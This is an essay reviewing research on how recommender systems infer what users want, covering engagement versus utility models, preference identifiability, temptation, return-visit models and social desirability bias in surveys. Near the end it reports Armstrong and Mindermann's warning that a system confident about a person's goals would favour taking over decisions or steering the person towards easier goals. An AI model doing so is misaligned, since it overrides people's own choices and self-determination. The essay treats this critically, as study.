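*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. The paper's model of a feed involves the same uncertainty. It assumes that the platform's operators want users to be happy and go wrong only because they judge happiness by how long people stay.

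In the model, a user watches items one after another and has two internal decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive. Each item appeals to it with probability p, and when one does, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. System 2 is reflective. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to it on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Watching an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. System 2 can end a session only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1, but it decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows how sessions tend to go.

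A session therefore has a wanted stretch and sometimes an unwanted one. The wanted stretch ends with probability 1 − q after each item, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. The chance that at least one unwanted item follows is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, and p + p² + p³ + … adds up to p/(1 − p). Each unwanted item brings nothing and costs W. Putting the stretches together gives:

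expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 stays away and the session never starts. Suppose that W is 1 and v is 1.5, and that Ruth's platform could offer her any of three feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
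| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Slightly more moreish | 0.9 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The moreish feed and the interesting one both keep Ruth for 14 items on average, although one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. If the platform raises p from 0.8 to 5/6, her sessions lengthen to 15 items, which looks like an improvement, but she gets nothing out of them. If p rises any further, she quits, and the platform's figures only rise until she does. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting in this way to going "cold turkey", and prove that when content varies only in moreishness, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

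An analyst who looked beyond the average session length could tell the interesting feed from the moreish one, given a long enough record, because session lengths vary more on the interesting feed. But a step in one of the paper's proofs implies that swapping p and q leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the total doesn't show which part of it the user wanted. Suppose that v is 3. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.8, Ruth sees on average ten wanted items and four unwanted ones, and her utility is 16. With q at 0.8 and p at 0.9, she sees five wanted items and nine unwanted ones, and her utility is 1. She keeps coming back in both cases, and no number of recorded sessions could show which feed she has.

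Moreishness isn't bad in itself, since content that grips system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. In one case the paper works through, W = 1, q = 0.9 and v = 1.5 + p, so v rises with p. Utility and session length both increase until p reaches about 0.68. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer while utility falls, until Ruth gives up at a p of about 0.93. Engagement can also mislead without any moreishness, as when someone who needed one short instructional video watches a long series of them. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything on it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does nearly as well as maximising utility, but clicks can't show that a platform meets those conditions.

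Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra evidence. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. It could insert a suggested break, which would make little difference to people who still want to watch but would lead people to leave if only system 1 was keeping them there. It could turn on autoplay and see which viewing increases most. If viewing of celebrity gossip increases far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. It could also count visits as well as minutes, because longer sessions from fewer people are a bad sign. Each of these methods works only if the designer is right about how the change affects p, q or v, and they acknowledge that data alone cannot confirm this.

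The paper also takes system 2's preferences to be the user's "actual" preferences. That seems fair for crisps. In Ruth's case, v and q measure whatever her reflective side approves of, and the model has no variable for how she came to approve of it. If she spends half an hour on the budget vote because her colleague would otherwise think less of her, her system 2 is in charge throughout, so the model counts the whole half hour as real value.

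### Any goal fits any behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues know what kind of mistake their user makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without this knowledge. To make the task as easy as possible, they supposed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer then has to split this behaviour into a goal and a "planner", the procedure that turns the goal into actions and includes all the person's biases and lapses.

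The split is never unique. For any behaviour and any goal whatever, some planner connects them. All of these fit Ruth's record perfectly:

| What Ruth wants | How she goes about it |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Flawlessly |
| Nothing at all | She acts in fixed ways that no goal affects |
| To avoid everything she does | She picks the worst available option every time |
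| To learn pottery and see fewer clips | Sensibly, except that she gives in to temptation at night |
| To avoid pottery and see more clips | By the reverse of that procedure, so that the two reversals cancel out |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Any explanation of Ruth has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The explanations in the top three rows of the table each add only one short instruction to that program, such as "reward her for whatever she does", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible account in the fourth row has to specify how strongly temptation affects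 her at midnight and at noon, and for clips and for film trailers. Real biases are irregular in this way. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The paper offers arguments of this kind for its conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but does not prove it. The last row of the table doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to a program's length, so we can't even distinguish what Ruth wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

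People judge each other's wants all day and often agree, so one could reasonably object that nobody believes the last row. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not get from observation alone. A designer can also build in these "normative assumptions", so inference is still possible. But somebody has to choose them, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to expect disagreement about the choice. For instance, Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

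Another solution is to look at how a decision is made. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, although Bob has been betting as though his is even stronger. She may want his money and expect to win because the probabilities favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code would show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That would work only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and a feed can't inspect Ruth's reasoning in this way. It could still observe her in other circumstances, much as an onlooker could watch Alice play a hand in which she has seen Bob's cards and knows whose hand is stronger.

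### Restoring inference by assuming a particular mistake

Methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips. Random slips average out over time, but Ruth gives in nearly every night, so an algorithm that treats departures from her goals as noise will count them as strong evidence that she wants clips. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, instead specified particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimated them together with the preferences. If Ruth has that bias, an evening when she leaves her phone in the kitchen reveals more about what she wants than an evening when it is beside the bed. The method can recover her preferences if it includes the bias she has, but if it includes the wrong one, it may reach the wrong answer with great confidence.

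*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024), a paper for the 2025 conference on recommender systems, uses a recent version of this strategy. It gives each item two hidden values for each user. Enrichment is what the user gets out of the item, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. One of the authors once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* by post from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

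The method compares what people choose with how they rate things afterwards. Both depend on a mixture of enrichment and temptation, but the paper assumes that ratings give more weight to enrichment, because rating something involves more thought than picking it. Suppose that enrichment makes up a quarter of the score behind Ruth's choices and three quarters of the score behind her ratings. If a celebrity clip has a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 4, then:

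0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 8

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 4

The only solution is an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. Choices alone would give one equation with two unknowns, so the ratings are needed to solve for both. The solution also depends on the weights. If Ruth's ratings reflected only enrichment, the same scores would put the clip's enrichment at 4. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with the other unknowns by fitting many users and items at once and assuming that a few hidden features account for everyone's tastes.

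The assumption that ratings are more reflective than choices also determines which hidden value is enrichment and which is temptation. Without it, someone could swap the two labels, adjust the weights to match, and fit every choice and rating equally well. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable, and it is fairly plausible. But a rating can be more thoughtful than a choice and still not reflect the user's own values any better. Ruth might give a documentary five stars because it is the kind of film that deserves five stars, and the method would count it as enriching her.

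Anwar and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, where it outperformed recommenders based on clicks, on ratings, on enrichment alone and on temptation alone. They also tested it on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films a person was choosing between, so they simulated those choices and treated the ratings as pure enrichment. The method did best again, but the simulation was built on the method's own assumptions, and no real viewers acted on its recommendations.

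### Anchoring value to a trusted signal

Another approach is to find one signal whose meaning is clear and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using three days of data from millions of users. They treated whether the user valued each notification as a hidden yes-or-no fact. Their trusted signal, or anchor, was the "See less often" button. They assumed nobody presses it on a notification they value.

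The anchor helps the analyst interpret other behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people press the button on one in ten of the notifications they don't value. If 1,000 opened notifications lead to 20 presses, about 200 were not valued and 800 were. If 1,000 notifications that people replied to lead to only two presses, about 20 were not valued and 980 were. So a reply is much better evidence of value than opening is, and the analyst learns this without deciding in advance what a reply is worth. The full method does the same for every combination of clicks, replies, video views and time spent.

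The arithmetic works only if the anchor meets three conditions. Whether people press the button must depend on value, whatever else they have done. Pressing it must not cause any other behaviour in the model. And a press must be equally strong evidence of value whether or not the user opened the notification first. The analyst also has to know how often people press the button on things they don't value, which logs don't record. Milli and colleagues derived this rate by assuming that users value half of all notifications, and by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, a step they describe as a heuristic for a rough estimate. In the invented example, if people press the button on only one unwanted notification in 20, the share of opened notifications that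 they value drops from 80 to 60 per cent. Replies still rank higher, so a feed could use the ranking even if the percentages were wrong.

The analyst must also state which behaviours lead to which. An early version of the Twitter study's model assumed that opening or clicking on a notification had no influence on pressing the button, and most behaviour then counted as evidence against value. A click lowered the probability that the user valued the notification from 50 to 32 per cent, because people often click to find out what something is and only then decide that they want less of it. After Milli and colleagues added that connection, a click raised the probability to 65 per cent and a reply raised it to 93. These results are more believable, but the researchers recognised the improvement because they already had a view of what clicks and replies ought to mean.

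They acknowledge that the anchor and the structure of the model give "value" its meaning, so a designer who chooses a different anchor will measure something slightly different. They rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a post or to end a conversation politely. They recommend checking any measure in other ways, for example by comparing it with survey answers, studying why people press particular buttons, and watching whether more users complain or leave.

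"See less often" might fail the same check for Ruth. Suppose she presses it on a celebrity clip because her colleague is looking over her shoulder, and never presses it on the budget vote because she would feel shallow. The method would then infer that she values political news and not clips. More presses would make this estimate more precise without correcting it, because her embarrassment is part of the anchor.

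### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, who worked at Meta, looked for the extra information in when people come back. Their idea is that an impulsive session may draw someone back within hours but leaves no lasting effect, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for a long time. They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, and which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Ruth's rate of visits at any moment is:

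rate = μ + the sum, over her past visits, of [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and s is the time since a given visit. The α₁ term is the impulsive effect, which decays at rate β₁, and the α₂ term is the useful effect, which decays at the slower rate β₂. With the values used in most of the paper's simulations (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1), after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to 2 per cent of its initial strength and the useful effect to 37 per cent.

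The size of each effect depends on what Ruth saw. The platform describes each item by a list of numbers and averages the lists for the items in a session. Ruth has two hidden lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. The better the session's average matches one of them, the larger the corresponding effect. The platform then searches for the hidden lists and decay rates that make her pattern of visits most probable. If clips bring her back the same night but not the following week, and tutorials bring her back the following week, it will infer that she finds clips moreish and tutorials useful. It can then rank items by usefulness alone.

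Agarwal and colleagues prove that the answer is unique and that the estimates approach it as data accumulate. The proof requires the two decay rates to differ and the sessions to be varied enough to reveal every dimension of Ruth's taste. It also requires that what she sees does not depend on when she made earlier visits. A working feed would normally break this condition, because it uses each visit to choose what to show at the next.

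The experiments used visits simulated from the same model. When usefulness and moreishness conflicted even slightly, a recommender that maximised both together delivered little more than half as much usefulness as the new method. When the two decay rates were equal, the new method could no longer separate the two lists. It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions for a single simulated user, which would take Ruth 280 years at ten visits a day. The paper suggests pooling the records of similar users, which would help if those users found similar things useful and didn't only click on similar things.

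The proof shows that a platform could separate a fast-fading effect from a slow-fading one, but calling the slow one "utility" is an interpretation. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of how their visits go. That might describe Ruth after two years of watching clips at midnight. External standards can also last a long time. If her colleague asks about the news every Monday, a session of political news could bring her back on Sundays for as long as they share an office. In response to doubts about their assumptions, Agarwal and colleagues cite other research which found that long-term retention goes along with utility. They argue that their method should therefore at least point in a better direction than engagement does when averaged over many users. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to reduce the influence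 of impulses, but it doesn't help with wants that come from other people.

### A want plus social pressure

All four ways of modelling the user either divide a person into an impulsive part and a reflective part, or separate what someone values from what merely holds their attention. They count everything on the reflective or valued side as the person's own. They can therefore correct the mistake of treating an impulse as a want, but none of them includes a term for an external standard.

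A very simple model shows what such a term would involve. It is an illustration made up for this purpose and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that whenever Ruth answers a survey question:

answer = want + social pressure

Suppose a user rates her interest in political news at 8 out of 10. She may want it at 8 and feel no pressure, or want it at 3 and feel pressure that raises her answer by 5. If her friends find politics tedious, she might even want it at 9 and lower her answer by 1. Asking her again next week, or asking a million other people, doesn't solve the problem, because every answer is the sum of two unknowns. However carefully the company words the question, it cannot separate a person's own interest from the effect of pressure using only one kind of answer.

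The company can learn more by varying the pressure. Suppose Ruth answers 8 when she believes her colleagues will see the answer on her profile, and 5 when she believes nobody will. If her want is the same both times, being seen adds 3 points to her answer. The company can then measure the effect of pressure instead of guessing it, just as it can measure moreishness by switching autoplay on and off.

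However, this measures the effect of being seen, not the want itself. Ruth's private 5 still includes any pressure she feels when she is alone. It could reflect a want of 5 with no pressure, or a want of 2 raised to 5 by the thought of what her colleague would say. Promising confidentiality would not remove that kind of pressure. The company could vary it, perhaps by asking her to imagine that her colleague had changed jobs, but could never be sure it had reduced the pressure to zero. And if she has come to share her colleague's standard completely, whether the remaining 2 or 3 points are pressure at all is a philosophical question.

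A person who has just answered a question in public will remember the answer when the private version arrives, so a company would normally show each version to a different random half of its users. Comparing the two halves gives the average effect of answering in public. An average of 3 points might mean that everybody adds 3, or that half of all users add 6 and the others add nothing. The company could correct its estimate of what users as a whole want, but it would have no good reason to subtract 3 from Ruth's answer. Experiments on real surveys are needed to measure how large such effects are.

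### When to hold back

A recommender that is unsure what Ruth wants doesn't have to act on its best guess. Anwar and colleagues show that when users can be tempted, an extra recommendation can do harm, because a tempting item can displace a better one, or something better that the user would have done away from the screen. In standard theory it can't, since the user may ignore it. Their rule for what to recommend scores each item by adding two products: the chance that the user will pick it times its enrichment, and the chance that she won't times the enrichment of whatever she would do instead.

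These values for Ruth late in the evening are invented. In one case, she would otherwise go to sleep before an early start, which is worth 10 to her. In the other, she would otherwise scroll through a different app, which is worth 1.

| Recommendation | Enrichment | Chance she picks it | Expected enrichment if the alternative is sleep | Expected enrichment if the alternative is another app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
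| Celebrity clip | 2 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Pottery tutorial | 9 | 0.40 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Televised pottery contest | 5 | 0.85 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Nothing | – | – | 10.0 | 1.0 |

If she would otherwise sleep, the platform does best to recommend nothing, but if she would otherwise scroll elsewhere, the contest is a better recommendation than the tutorial because she is much more likely to watch it. The right choice therefore depends on what she would do away from the platform, which the platform can't observe. Anwar and colleagues propose brief surveys about how people spend their time elsewhere, though social pressure can distort those answers, as it can other survey answers. The paper also limits the rule to services where people choose what to watch, because an item in a feed has usually affected the user by the time they could decline it.

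That rule uses a best estimate of each value. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* also accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. One of its two tests allows a suggestion only if the probability that the user will be better off, after travel costs, is above a threshold. The other allows it only if the expected regret is small, where regret is the gap in value between the suggestion and the user's best alternative. A restaurant across town could pass the probability test because the evening would probably be worth the drive, but fail the regret test because there is a better restaurant nearby. The paper describes the regret test as a comparison with what users would have found on their own, but its formula uses the best option available anywhere, which is a much stricter standard because people often miss the best option when left to themselves.

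The probability test also doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose there is an even chance that Ruth's vote for political news was really her colleague's. Filling her feed with news would be worth 6 to her if the want is her own and −6 if it isn't. Adding one short report a day would be worth 2 or −0.5 in the same two cases. Each option has a one-half probability of a good result, so a threshold of 80 per cent would block both. But filling the feed has an expected value of zero, while the single report has an expected value of 0.75. The report also makes it easy for her to ask for more or none. When a system is unsure what someone wants, a small, reversible step can be better than acting confidently or doing nothing.

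All these rules require the system to represent its own uncertainty. A model without a term for social pressure will treat Ruth's survey answers, her ratings and her use of "See less often" as evidence that she wants political news. Its confidence will grow with each one and pass any threshold just when its estimate is most wrong. To hold back for the right reason, the system would have to consider both that Ruth wants the news herself and that her responses reflect what her colleague wants, and detect that its data favour neither explanation.

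Armstrong and Mindermann also warn about systems that do become confident. If a system is confident that it knows a person's goals and that the person pursues them badly, its calculations will favour taking over the decision. They may favour even more strongly steering the person towards a different goal that is easier to satisfy, provided the system assigns some small probability to that goal having been the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as leading the person to act in ways that serve their goals badly, and they point out that this definition includes no notion of self-determination. By that definition, a feed that locked Ruth out at half past eleven every night would not be overriding her preferences, as long as it was right about the clips.

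## What people say they want from a feed

Clicks alone can't show whether someone wanted to see a post or clicked on impulse, so researchers and platforms also ask people directly. The most common method is to ask people to rate individual posts. For example, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected people's views on posts from their own Twitter feeds. Ratings give people something concrete to judge, but nobody can rate every post, and a few ratings are a poor guide to how a whole feed should look. People may also rate a report on a budget vote by how good it is rather than how much they want to read it.

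A researcher can instead give the user a budget of points to divide among kinds of content. She can't ask for more of everything, so she has to decide what to give up. But if the instructions mention her "ideal" feed, she may divide the points as she thinks an ideal citizen would. An interview lets her explain herself, but she may want the interviewer's good opinion, and she can pick up hints about which reasons the interviewer considers good. The researcher could also give her a pile of posts and ask her to build a feed. This shows what mixture she prefers, such as one political report for every ten clips, but she may arrange the posts to suit the researcher who will look at them.

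### Building a feed for somebody else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) combined a points budget, interviews and feed-building. Its participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. In an online survey, each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and was told to react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed.

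The researchers classed half the posts in the survey as low quality. For news outlets, they used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores sources from 0 to 100, and set the cutoff at 60. CNN and Fox News counted as trustworthy, while Breitbart and Daily Kos did not. They also classed conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan pages as low quality, and fact-checks and science posts as high. These labels are judgements about sources, made by people other than the participants. Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more.

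Kim and colleagues also selected participants for showing a gap. Of the 38 people who passed the first checks, they excluded four whose coins and behaviour did not conflict, because they assumed that gaps exist and wanted to learn how people make sense of them. Twenty of the remaining 34 completed the interviews and stayed in the analysis. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are, and it defined a gap broadly. Anyone who engaged with low-quality content and then gave that category one coin or none counted as having a gap. But ten coins among eight posts is an average of only 1.25 each, so someone who spread the coins almost evenly and clicked on a bit of everything would qualify, although their answers and behaviour agree. The instructions also encouraged different responses in the two tasks, by asking for instinct in one and an ideal in the other.

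The interviews took about an hour. Each participant chose one of three fictional personas: a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old "free thinker" or a 21-year-old conservative. They described the values that should guide this person's ideal feed, then arranged 15 posts to match, removing any they thought didn't belong. Afterwards they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by the engagement each had received on Facebook.

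The participants' feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and one called the engagement ranking a "war zone". However, they had just spent about twenty minutes working on their own feeds, and the engagement ranking was not personalised for anyone. Some of their criticisms were also doubtful. One participant complained that the engagement ranking never showed another side, but the two kinds of feed were about equally mixed by the paper's measure of political balance.

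Kim and colleagues used personas so that participants would not have to defend their own habits. This probably reduced social desirability bias, but it meant that participants were deciding for someone else. Kim and colleagues describe the task as a way to elicit judgements about how feeds should work "rather than expressions of the personal preferences of participants". Participants understood it that way too. One discarded a dark story because the persona didn't "need to deal with something like this". Another wanted the persona to see opposing views so that they wouldn't believe their own side could do no wrong. A third included posts they personally disliked because an independent might want to see both sides. These participants were considerate about what would be good for a stranger, but Ruth's colleague could be just as considerate in choosing for her and still put the budget vote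 at the top of her feed.

The choice of personas made civic-minded answers more likely. All three take an interest in politics and talk about it with others, and none opens the app to unwind. Interviewers also followed a script that listed values to discuss, "such as relevance, diversity, trustworthiness, educational value". All four were among the six values participants raised most. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness and nine mentioned educational value, but only five mentioned entertainment, which wasn't listed in the script. Young people might have given the same answers unprompted, but the study can't show that they would.

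To check the coins, Kim and colleagues compared them with feeds that the same people built within the following week. The coins matched these feeds better than they matched the engagement ranking, and the 14 participants who explained their coins cited values. Their answers were evidently not random. But someone who had absorbed an external standard would apply it consistently in both tasks, so the agreement does not show whether the standard was their own.

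Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them had taken the company's point of view, and one explained that the goal was to keep people on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts. A feed that someone builds by hand can therefore misrepresent even the values they have just stated. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have distanced participants from how they think about their own feeds. They could have measured this by also having everyone build a feed for themselves, with half the participants building that one first.

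### Reasons for wanting help

People can also be wrong about their reasons when they are choosing for themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people who handle email at work played a project manager at a large technology company. The researchers wrote 16 situations with an AI model's help, covering every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, the reply took much effort, the sender was important and the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to.

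The researchers used these 750 choices to estimate how strongly each situation attracted requests for help, with the same kind of formula that turns raters' choices into a reward model. Effort correlated with that strength at about 0.6, and urgency did not correlate with it. An important sender and a routine request each had a correlation of about 0.24, too weak to be statistically significant with 16 situations. Yet when participants ranked the four features at the end, they put urgency first (average rank 2.06) and effort second (2.18).

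The paper overstates this result when it calls it a complete inversion, because the two average ranks are close together and effort, the best predictor of people's choices, came second. The researchers also tested how well the rankings could predict the choices. A rule that gave urgency 40 per cent of the weight and effort 30 per cent was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for a rule with equal weights and 61.3 per cent for one with weights based on the choices themselves. That last rule had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it was predicting.

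The final question also differed from the earlier ones because it was about what makes an email "worth drafting". A participant could reasonably think an urgent email is most worth drafting and still prefer to write it without AI. The question listed urgency first, then effort, sender and routine, and participants on average ranked their importance in the same order. Some may have left the list roughly as they found it.

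The paper attributes the mismatch partly to social desirability bias and partly to urgent emails being easier to remember. It notes that participants mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the reasons they gave on the spot but in 66 per cent of their reflections afterwards. Much of that rise occurred because the two emails were equally urgent in 56 of the 120 possible pairs, so urgency could not have decided those choices, and because each later answer covered nearly three times as many themes. Participants also mentioned quality and a personal touch, but the situations never varied either of these, so the study could not detect whether they mattered.

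Better evidence of social desirability bias comes from participants who felt uncomfortable with AI. They all ranked urgency first and effort near the bottom, as one might expect if they felt they needed a respectable excuse. But they might also have found urgent emails more stressful and therefore easier to remember. The exit survey asked participants whether they worried about what coworkers would think of their using AI for emails. The case for social desirability would be much stronger if the most worried participants had also overrated urgency the most, but the paper does not report the answers, so this plausible explanation remains untested.

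### What should spread and what someone wants to see

An older survey, *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje, Robertson and colleagues, 2023), asked 511 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, what goes viral on social media and what should. Researchers often cite it as evidence of what users want, which is a different question. People thought that divisive, negative and false content was likely to go viral but should not, and that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but was unlikely to. Their answers varied little with their politics or use of social media.

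Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, took these answers to show that people dislike much of what spreads, and named the mismatch the "paradox of virality". But whether something should go viral is a question about everybody's feed. Ruth could think that celebrity gossip gets far too much public attention and still want a clip after dinner. She could think that everyone should see a flood warning for the next county without wanting it herself. These invented answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, contain no contradiction:

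| | Should spread widely | Ruth wants it in her own feed |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clips | 2 | 5 |
| Political news | 6 | 3 |
| Pottery tutorials | 3 | 6 |

Most of the people who disapprove of false posts may also not be the ones spreading them, which would help explain the paradox. Rathje and Van Bavel mention an estimate that about 0.1 per cent of Twitter's users share about 80 per cent of the misinformation there. The wording of such questions matters too, because hardly anyone will agree that misinformation should spread, whatever they read themselves. Kim and colleagues avoided labels such as "divisive content" in their survey for this reason.

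A platform can ask two separate questions, one about people in general and one about the user's own feed. Ruth can then answer the first by saying that political news matters, and may feel less need to repeat it in answer to the second. Or, having just praised political news, she may feel that she ought to want some. Asking half of users the personal question first would show how much the order matters. Asking both questions doesn't remove all pressure from the personal answer, since Ruth's colleague thinks that she in particular should follow the budget vote.

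### Lowering the pressure on an answer

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of attempts by economists and psychologists to get honest answers to awkward questions. It defines the norm that distorts an answer as what respondents believe a typical member of their group thinks one should say, so the norm is their perception of an external standard. People may adjust their answers to fit it because they fear material consequences such as a fine, fear other people's judgement, or want to keep a good opinion of themselves.

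The size of the bias varies widely. In a Ugandan study that checked answers against independent evidence, 85 per cent of businesses that evaded tax denied it. In Norway, what people told election researchers about voting agreed with the official register 96 per cent of the time. *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, an analysis of thirty years of research with one indirect method, found that the bias was often below ten percentage points. A respectable answer is therefore not necessarily false. Researchers can check answers about tax or voting against records, but there is no record of what people want from a feed. They can measure how much answers change when they ask differently, but then have to argue that the new answers are closer to the truth.

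The simplest remedy is anonymity. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see dependence on AI, used an anonymous online questionnaire to collect accounts of relying on chatbots. Anonymity can reduce the fear of consequences and of other people's judgement if respondents believe the promise. If researchers stress it too much, they may alert people that the question is sensitive. Anonymity also doesn't help when someone is protecting their own self-image, and it creates a practical problem for platforms, because a company can't adjust Ruth's feed to suit her answer without knowing that the answer is hers.

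Interviewers can't offer the same anonymity, but researchers can choose who asks the questions. For *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt over AI use, trained undergraduates interviewed 19 fellow computing students and avoided asking about particular emotions. A student may speak more freely to another student than to a lecturer, but may also care most about what other students think.

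In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) used indirect questioning, asking 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. About 60 per cent said they used it, but the students estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did. The two figures should be close, since every student is also somebody's peer. When the researchers asked students to explain the gap, many cited shame and fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*. The public broadcaster KQED noted that students might be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. The students' explanations favour underreporting, but they are also opinions about what other people do.

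The direction of the bias depends on the local norm, so a platform can't apply a standard correction. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Hal Weitzman suggested that employees might exaggerate their use of AI where employers encourage it, and Imas agreed that context matters.

Bursztyn and colleagues describe a variation that measures the norm itself. Researchers ask one group how many other people *would say* they agree with a policy, and another group how many *would truly* agree. Suppose a platform did this for political news, and users guessed that 70 per cent of people would say they wanted more but that only 40 per cent really did. That would be good evidence that users see the respectable answer as different from the honest one, but the platform still wouldn't know which one Ruth had given.

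A more indirect approach is to avoid the loaded question. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) asked 214 university teachers practical questions, such as how confident they were of detecting AI use and whether they would share their prompts, and inferred their attitudes from the answers. It didn't ask outright whether AI was necessary. This makes the respectable answer harder to guess, but the researchers have to decide what each pattern of answers means and may impose their own view.

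List experiments hide individual answers from the researcher. Suppose a platform suspects that people play down their liking for gossip. It shows a random half of its users three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and asks how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements and a fourth, "I like having celebrity gossip in my feed". If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 2.0, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 per cent of users like gossip. If only 35 per cent say so when asked directly, the 25-point gap estimates how much social pressure lowers the direct figure.

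The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the others. In the Ugandan tax study, it was less accurate than asking directly, which the researchers blamed on confusion over the task. The method also needs large samples, and it can't help to personalise a feed because it conceals individual answers. If Ruth reports that three statements are true, the platform can't tell whether gossip is one of them. Ruth still knows her own answer, so the method doesn't remove any reluctance to admit it to herself.

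When self-image is the problem, a more forgiving question may help. A survey could begin, "People use their feeds for different things, including switching off after work." Ruth might find it easier to admit that she likes the clips. Bursztyn and colleagues describe the evidence for this technique as mixed. The opening can also suggest that the researcher expects people to say they are switching off.

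### Giving people what they ask for

Another way to test a stated preference is to act on it and see whether the person is content with the result. For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built an app that used AI to rewrite Associated Press stories while keeping the facts the same. Users could make the news more positive, more negative, simpler or more entertaining. One group could also choose a liberal or conservative slant, and another could choose "Facts Only". The researchers paid people to use the app for ten days, and participants averaged about four minutes a day. Someone who said they wanted sober reporting but didn't would have to spend that time reading it.

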